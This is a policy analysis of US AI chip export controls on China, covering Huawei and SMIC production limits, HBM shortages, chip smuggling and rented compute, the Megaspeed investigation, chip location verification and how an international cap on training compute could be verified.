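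SMIC makes the 950's processors with N+3, a 7-nanometre-class process. It cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses deep ultraviolet light and builds up the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and costs more. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

SMIC also gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yield, the share of chips that work, but a simple model shows why large chips are hard for SMIC. If defects fall at random on a wafer, then

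yield = e^(−defects per mm² × chip area in mm²)

Epoch supposes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. Each chip measures 137 square millimetres, which implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, only 18% of the 665-square-millimetre pieces of silicon in Huawei's previous AI chip, the 910C, would be free of defects, compared with 35% of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in the 950. This difference probably explains why Huawei made the pieces smaller. The share of usable pieces may be higher in practice because designers can switch off faulty parts of a chip.

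SMIC's capacity is growing. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend production would need at most 20,000 of them. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase capacity fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month over two years, which implies that SMIC started with about 20,000. If that lower figure is right, SMIC had little room to make Ascends alongside phone chips when the expansion began. Either way, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck soon.

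### The memory shortage

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM but has not said who makes it.

Huawei has so far relied heavily on foreign memory. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect, and that the stockpile will run out in 2026. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The last column of the table divides Epoch's total according to the speed of each chip.

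| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign memory account for about 43% of this computing power. Many of the 910C's processors also reportedly came from TSMC, and Epoch says Huawei bought them in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Huawei's recent growth therefore overstates what China can make by itself. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also looks optimistic given Downing's report. If Huawei shipped none of them this year, its total would fall by 14%.

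Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. On these estimates, Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, with less than 4% of Nvidia's total computing power, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, and an unconfirmed Bloomberg report in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* said production would roughly double in 2026. Doubling Epoch's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 gives a similar total. These reports probably all draw on Huawei's own plans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

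The shortage has raised prices. In September CNews, citing Reuters, reported that prices of Chinese AI chips had risen 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because of the cost of memory. Huawei raised the 950DT's list price to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. According to Epoch's figures, Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000, but has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth and does nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations per second.

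### A push that began before 2022

China wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority of its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, and SMIC was already making a simple 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin before the controls. On this view, the controls did not create the drive for self-sufficiency, and the limits on equipment slowed it.

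The timing only partly supports this view, because American pressure also began before 2022. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. Some of the investment made before the chip rules was therefore already a response to American controls. But the fund and the plan predate both listings, so Beijing would very probably have backed its chipmakers anyway.

The other account is that the controls pushed China's chip industry forward by sending it customers. As recently as late 2024, Nvidia supplied the vast majority of the AI chips that Chinese cloud companies used, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have since placed large orders with Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek let Huawei's engineers prepare for its V4 model before release but did not give Nvidia or AMD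 the same access. Huawei probably would not have won all this business if Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia chips that were several times faster.

New customers should also help Huawei improve CANN, its chip-programming software, which is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch expects Chinese developers to give Huawei early knowledge of new model designs, though it says they still choose Nvidia when they can.

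The two accounts are compatible, because the controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's chips while those on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many it can make. In 2026 supply limited Huawei's sales more than demand did. Prices were rising, and Tom's Hardware expected demand for the 950PR to exceed the 750,000 that Huawei planned to make. An H200 sold to China that year would have taken little business from Huawei and added almost all of its computing power to China's total, as Dario Amodei's side of the debate fears. The extra revenue and better software will help Huawei more once it has enough memory chips to expand production.

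### Studies of earlier controls

Economists have studied how Chinese companies responded to other American export controls. None of the studies below isolates the effect of the AI chip rules, but they give some idea of how companies adapt when they lose an American supplier.

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) first looked at the American suppliers of Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List and two related lists. They identified these suppliers using a database of business relationships and compared them with American companies of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists. The comparison ran from three years before a customer's listing to three years after.

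The suppliers cut ties even with Chinese customers that were not on a list. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than the comparison companies did, perhaps because they feared the goods would be resold to a listed firm. They also formed about 40% fewer new relationships in China. (The paper's text gives 60% to 68%, but its coefficients imply about 40%.) They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6%, their workforce shrank by 6.6%, and their combined market value fell by about $130 billion. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

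The Chinese companies adapted more quickly. After a listing, they formed roughly 50% to 60% more relationships with new Chinese suppliers than comparable firms did, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers in US-allied countries also gained revenue. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, which sold machines to Chinese chipmakers for years before the Dutch government restricted its exports.

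This is good evidence that denying exports to China gives Chinese suppliers new customers. But the study counts suppliers without measuring the quality of their products, so a company that replaces an excellent American part with a poor Chinese one appears to have made up its loss.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that the replacements were not enough. It used financial records of public and private Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024 to compare firms on the Entity List with unlisted firms. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, and most of the effects lasted. It did not significantly change firms' solvency, so they tended to shrink rather than fail. The data could not show whether some had moved business into new, unlisted companies, so the true losses may be smaller.

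The best evidence that controls can encourage innovation comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. BIS had considered 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Research spending rose by 49% and patent applications by 41% at the companies that lost access. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted products, patent applications in the related technologies more than quadrupled.

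BIS considered military value, how much American companies exported and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere when it chose the 18 products, so the companies that imported them may have differed from other companies in other ways too. The extra research did not soon make up for the lost trade. The affected companies' imports of the restricted products from all countries fell by 55%, so suppliers outside the United States did not replace the American ones. The study measured research more directly than production, and many of the products were probably easier to copy than a stack of HBM.

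Studies disagree about whether the Entity List increases innovation at the companies it targets. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found more patents and research spending at targeted companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. Other research finds fewer patents, and of lower quality, mainly because the companies collaborated less with American inventors. The studies suggest that Chinese companies probably work harder to replace what they lose, but not that they are likely to catch up soon.

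Opponents of the controls can't assume that the sales American companies lose will go to Chinese ones. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), an Information Technology and Innovation Foundation paper that recommends keeping the controls to a minimum, models a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, but only $9 billion would go to companies in mainland China. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and European ones $15 billion. This suggests that American companies' losses are a poor guide to how much the controls help Huawei, although the model covers all kinds of chips and doesn't estimate Chinese companies' gains after the first year.

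### When sales reopened

Sales of American chips to China do not seem to have surged when Washington relaxed its rules, which suggests that Chinese companies did not depend on the chips or that Beijing did not welcome that dependence. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in the summer of 2025, Beijing reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought this meant the Chinese "are worried about the Nvidia chips becoming the standard in China", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025). By November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company's revenue from China had fallen to zero.

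The H200 was a better test, because it was far faster than the H20 and anything Huawei could offer. The almost 880,000 chips BIS approved had at least as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year, and the 3.4 million requested would have had nearly four times as much. But few arrived, and Nvidia stopped its shipments even though it still had approvals, as the Associated Press reported.

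The applications may overstate demand, because companies that expect only partial approval may ask for more than they need. Even so, Beijing was willing to give up a lot of computing power to make companies use Chinese chips. Chinese companies can therefore depend on Nvidia without giving Washington much influence over Beijing.

The H200 episode cannot show how many chips Beijing turned away. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* attributes the delays to customs disputes, Washington's conditions on how buyers used the chips, and official advice to buy Chinese. Nvidia says that licensing took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Some companies could also rent faster chips abroad, so low imports don't prove they could manage without American technology.

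The episode is also a poor test of what would have happened without the controls, because reopening sales for a few months could not undo Beijing's distrust of the supply. By 2026 Chinese officials had seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again within three months. A government that expects another ban has good reason to support its own suppliers even when better chips are on sale. The alleged back doors in the H20 gave Beijing another argument against relying on Nvidia. Beijing might have welcomed Nvidia's chips if it had trusted the supply, but its industrial policy before 2018 suggests it would still have wanted an alternative.

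### How long the lever can last

Washington's influence over finished chips has already weakened, because Beijing has shown that it can do without many of those on offer. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines should last longer. Epoch compares what Nvidia can make with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. The gap in computing power is the product of two ratios, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory:

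2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, which would shrink the advantage in memory. Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows because its chips improve faster. If these forecasts hold, the HBM control will be much less effective by 2028, while the limits on chipmaking machines will matter more because they keep SMIC from making denser processors.

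In this scenario, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The real figure will probably be higher, since the scenario leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR that use slower memory. Epoch calculates that Huawei would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese factories. Under optimistic assumptions about those factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

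Forecasts this far ahead deserve some caution. The 2022 rule was meant to keep China from making advanced processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, yet within a year Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC. Huawei is now trying to get around the limits on SMIC's machines by stacking two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The American controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the two layers, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. But Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, and large, hot AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips.

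The chip controls could therefore help the US stay ahead until at least 2030, as long as Washington keeps the equipment controls and allied governments enforce theirs. They will be useful for a much shorter time if the aim is to keep China from training a model of a given size. A tenth of Huawei's output in the 2028 scenario would equal 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, these could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, if Huawei's software can keep so many chips working together. Nvidia's much larger output that year would not prevent that training run.

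## What the US can check on its own: smuggling and rented computing

Any estimate of China's computing power has to include chips that nobody has counted, because smugglers don't report their shipments and cloud companies rarely disclose who rents from them. China has not agreed to inspections, so the US government has to infer what it can from company records, visits to third countries, informants and intelligence.

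### What BIS can see

Records are the easiest source to check. Licence applications name the buyer and the intended use, and BIS can ask an exporter for its sales records. But many Nvidia chips go first to companies that build them into servers and resell them, so investigators can learn little about later sales from Nvidia's own records. Jensen Huang told senators in December that chips reach China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

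BIS also conducts end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer after delivery to confirm that the goods are there. BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation for checks in China, and it usually needs the host government's cooperation elsewhere. A successful visit shows only where the chips were that day.

Host governments help under their own laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). It does prosecute fraud and dishonesty under its own law, and it charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026. Breaking American export law may therefore not be a crime in Singapore unless the buyer also does something dishonest, such as lying about where servers are going.

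BIS has few people for this work. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave the whole agency $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and almost a quarter more for 2026. Prosecutors valued the chips in one 2026 case at $2.5 billion, more than ten times the agency's annual budget.

Informants could make up for some of this, because a shipping clerk who has seen the real delivery address may know more than an inspector could learn in a day. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a BIS programme to reward people who report illegal exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

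Intelligence agencies can find things that don't appear in any company's records, but governments are reluctant to reveal how they found them. The American official who alleged that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia would not explain how the government got its information. Such intelligence may be enough for officials deciding on a licence, but outsiders can't check it and prosecutors may be unable to use it in court.

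### How much gets through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The range is so wide because anyone making such an estimate has to extrapolate from the deals that journalists and investigators have uncovered and guess how many they missed.

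If the median is right and all the smuggled chips were H100s, they would equal about 14% of the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. At the low end of the range, the share would be 1%.

Nvidia has argued for something closer to the low end. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion the authorities and the press had found was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But that leaves out any smuggling that investigators and reporters haven't detected.

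The criminal cases suggest that the amounts smuggled are not trivial. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In November 2025 they charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China (MLex's *US charges US, Chinese citizens in AI chip scheme* (2025)). The next month they announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. President Trump had by then said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers (Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

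The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* puts a case that month with three defendants at $2.5 billion. At $40,000 a chip, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, that would buy about 60,000 chips, or fewer after paying for the rest of each server. If prosecutors can prove even half of that amount, the low end of the CNAS range looks too low, though the shipments may not all have taken place in 2024. More prosecutions don't necessarily mean more smuggling, since they also rise when investigators improve.

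Chinese companies may get more computing power from renting than from smuggling. King's lowest estimate is that they rent 670,000 H100-equivalents from American cloud companies, almost five times CNAS's median estimate for smuggling. They owned roughly one million at the end of 2025, so rented chips would make up two-fifths of the computing power they could use. In a November letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

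Rented chips should be easier to count than smuggled ones, because cloud companies bill their customers and so know how many chips each one uses and for how long. They don't publish these figures, but the government could demand them. The remote-access rule instead relies on suppliers and data centres to check customers, and a front company could still mislead them about its real owner. The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge, and Nvidia says it supports legislation to give BIS explicit authority.

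### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose links to Nvidia caused the controversy of November 2026, had by then been under investigation for about two years. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. Singapore's police and customs service began their own in February 2025 because they suspected that several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when buying servers. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then been sent elsewhere.

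In May 2025 American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. Jensen Huang later testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had made that decision after inspections of some shipments were blocked.

BIS officers visited Megaspeed on 24 June and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The American statement calls this a joint check with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a voluntary check and says it first learned then of American interest in Megaspeed. By that account, both governments had been investigating Megaspeed for four months without Singapore knowing about the American case.

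Cooperation was poor afterwards too. The Singaporean police wanted information about servers from Super Micro, which gave them little help. They raised this with American officials in July 2025 and have asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September. By November 2026 they had received only limited information. In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. It warned her for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, and barred her from returning. It is still investigating the company and six other people.

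On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not claim that they had diverted anything (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)).

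Jensen Huang's account of whether chips were diverted to China changed. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). On 1 December 2026 leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours. In his prepared statement, he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" (quoted in Curi's *Nvidia CEO draws GOP rebuke after 12-hour grilling* (2026)). Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, but had not specifically said they were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)).

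Two days later Huang was more direct. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee, Mollman and Feldman report. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible but was looking into it, and he denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

His testimony shows that Nvidia's chief executive now accepts that smugglers are getting its chips into China, but not that Megaspeed sent any there. The company denies wrongdoing, and as of the joint statement the Justice Department had announced no charges against it. American officials also suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, has said that investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy.

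The US had the seller's records, an interview with the chief executive and a visit to the company, yet after two years it had not said publicly whether the chips went to China. Some of the delay may have been political, since Lutnick was reportedly reluctant to provoke Beijing. But the investigation would have been easier if the chips could have transmitted their location.

### How a chip can show where it is

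Location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. Each chip holds a secret digital key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number and returns it. The server checks the signature, which proves that the reply came from a device holding that chip's key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server also measures how long the reply took. Nothing travels faster than light, so

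distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the chip's reply arrives 1 millisecond after the request, the signal travelled at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. It is usually closer, because the chip needs some of that time to compute its signature and cables rarely run straight.

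Suppose a company has declared that its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A server in nearby Singapore should get replies within a few milliseconds. The nearest part of China's Hainan island is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre. The check can therefore rule out China without identifying the building in Johor that holds the chip. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would require replies in under 13 milliseconds.

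A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Repeating the test helps, since the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on how far the chip can be from the server. Adding servers in other places also helps. A chip that never replies might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet.

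### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act since May 2025. The original bill would require advanced AI chips and the computers containing them to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering (CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In early December it was awaiting a vote as part of the annual defence bill.

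Companies could satisfy the bill without the test described above, through inspections of their facilities or by attesting to where the chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland describes the December version as requiring either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". The bill's effect would therefore depend largely on the Commerce Department's detailed rules. A smuggler who has already lied to a supplier could presumably lie in an attestation, so the law might change little if the department accepted attestations alone. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found signals from the chips to be the cheapest of the three options. MIT Technology Review considers these signals the hardest to evade.

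In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Nvidia's products partly support Foster's version. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia presented in 2025, is software that customers install on their servers to monitor their chips. It reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses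 communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. These companies could use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia says the system already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but that is less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. The announcement gave no start date, and the requirement would not cover other buyers.

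### Objections to tracking

Anything that communicates with the outside world could give attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would weaken the systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. The risk depends on how much the feature does. A chip that only signs a random number gives an attacker little to exploit, and the Chip Security Act would not let anyone switch a chip off remotely. Software that collects data from a whole server and sends it abroad is a more attractive target.

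The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also argues that checks based on signals from the chips protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This is right about the basic test, which reveals a distance and no customer data, but Fleet Intelligence collects more. The part that runs on a customer's server is open source, so the customer can see from the code what it sends, but still has to trust Nvidia with the data.

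Some buyers may refuse tracked chips on principle. Beijing objected to tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20, and a company in Malaysia or the Gulf might prefer a Chinese chip to one that reports to an American firm. Supporters expect tracking to increase sales, because BIS could approve more exports to such countries if it could see that the chips stayed there. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by the location-technology company GeoComply, argues that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its real location. GeoComply would gain from a tracking law, but its point about smugglers is sound. Most foreign buyers would probably find an occasional signal easier to accept than a refused licence.

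Tampering is harder to deal with. A smuggler who has the chips can take them offline or remove the software. Someone who extracted a chip's key could make another device respond in its place. Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. Fleet Intelligence offers no such proof for the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

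A tracking system can be useful even if smugglers can disable it, because BIS can send an inspector to where a group of chips stopped replying. False alarms would limit the system's value. If 1% of the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers stopped replying in a month, BIS would have 1,000 chips to ask about, and a handful of officers could visit only a few sites. BIS would have to concentrate on cases where hundreds of chips stopped replying together.

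Tracking also cannot recover a smuggled chip. If it located one in Shenzhen, BIS would have evidence against the seller, but the new owner could disconnect the chip and keep using it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence to operate before connecting. That would give Washington more control over diverted chips, but it would also give Beijing more reason to fear that the US could switch off a Chinese data centre.

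### What location does not reveal

Even perfect location tracking would do little about rented computing. A chip in Johor that serves a developer in Beijing would pass every location test, because it is where its owner said it would be. BIS would need the data centre's customer records to learn who was using it. Tracking would also add little for the H200s that BIS has licensed for China, because they are there lawfully and the concern is who uses them and for what.

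Neither a location test nor a customer record shows what a chip is computing. The same thousand GPUs could be training a new model or running an existing one for customers. The strongest outside evidence about training so far comes from UnemploymentLabs, which found traces of Blackwell chips in finished models whose developers had published the weights.

American tracking rules wouldn't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves, either, such as Huawei's Ascends, which don't respond to Nvidia's servers. Outside estimates of how many Ascends exist will become less certain as more of their parts come from Chinese factories. If the controls push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, Washington will be able to track a smaller share of China's computing power, even if its methods improve.

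These checks also do not measure how much computing American developers use. The Chip Security Act concerns chips sent abroad, and Nvidia's new requirement exempts cloud companies in the United States. Even if American developers had to install the same software, the Chinese government would have no access to the results and no reason to trust a system that an American company runs for the American government.

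## How a limit on both sides could be verified

Under an agreement, the United States and China could each send inspectors into the other's data centres. How well the inspectors could check compliance would depend on the rule, which might be, for example, a ban on training runs of more than 10^25 FLOP.

Every owner of a large stock of chips would first declare where the chips are and how it uses them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out what inspectors would have to establish: that the declared jobs took place as described and followed the rule, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. A government that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest of these checks. If inspectors could catch 99% of breaches at declared sites but find only 30% of hidden sites, it would hide a site and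 face a 30% risk of being caught.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can compare the declarations with what the factories have produced. Every advanced AI chip should appear either on an owner's list or in a record of destroyed chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes starting the count at the factories. Fewer than two dozen could make chips at 14 nanometres or below at the time. Cameras could watch the key machines continuously. Records would show who held each wafer at every later step, until the finished chips reached their owners and were entered in an international directory. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would be held responsible.

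Counting new chips could work now if governments opened their factories to inspectors. Chips already sold are harder to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that 3.36 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Compulsory declarations would fill many of these gaps.

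The count would have to be very accurate. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and they would be only 0.05% of the world's stock. A directory that was 99.9% complete would still leave out enough chips for two such clusters.

### Looking for undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. A government can use five of them without the other side's permission: studying satellite images, energy use, customs data and financial transactions, and encouraging insiders to talk.

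Satellites can identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection becomes reliable at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size could break the limit in about a month, and one a tenth as large could break it in under ten months. The owner could also build underground and pump the heat into a lake, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention.

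Informants can reveal a site of any size. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and awarded $83 million in one case involving the bank Merrill Lynch. Money may not be enough for someone who exposes a secret state project to a foreign government, because they risk much more than a bank employee does. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, which would make it harder for an employer to cut its staff off from inspectors, though a small, loyal team could still keep a secret.

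Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the permitted amount of compute falls, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. They expect factory monitoring and checks at known sites to remain workable for longer. If factory monitoring succeeds, the search is mainly for chips made before the agreement. The problem would then shrink each year as those chips wear out, although better algorithms would let the remaining ones do more.

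### Checking what a declared chip has done

Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know whether it took part in a forbidden run. Shavit proposes a method that works even if they arrive weeks later:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, the chip's built-in software (firmware) pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory.
2. The firmware turns the copy into a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint, and stores it where the owner can't change it. The owner keeps the copy.
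3. The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and full sets of weights saved along the way.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints. For each one, the owner must produce the transcript of the run it came from.
5. The inspectors re-run a few short segments of the transcript, starting from one saved set of weights, and check that they arrive close to the next. Tiny hardware differences prevent an exact match.

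A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used. Re-running a few segments takes far less compute than repeating the whole run, but the owner has to store the saved weights, and each set can take up terabytes.

An owner might cheat by forging the transcript of a smaller, legal run that seems to end in the same weights. When Shavit wrote, researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the re-running test, and he left a secure version as an open problem. An owner could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to begin from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. But developers often have good reasons to continue training a finished model, so inspectors would have to add up the compute of all the stages.

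The firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and anyone trying to cheat would want to use those chips.

### How many chips to inspect

Random sampling makes it unnecessary to inspect every chip. Suppose 5% of equally sized samples contain evidence of a breach. One random check misses it with probability 0.95, so the chance that 60 checks find at least one piece of evidence is

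1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

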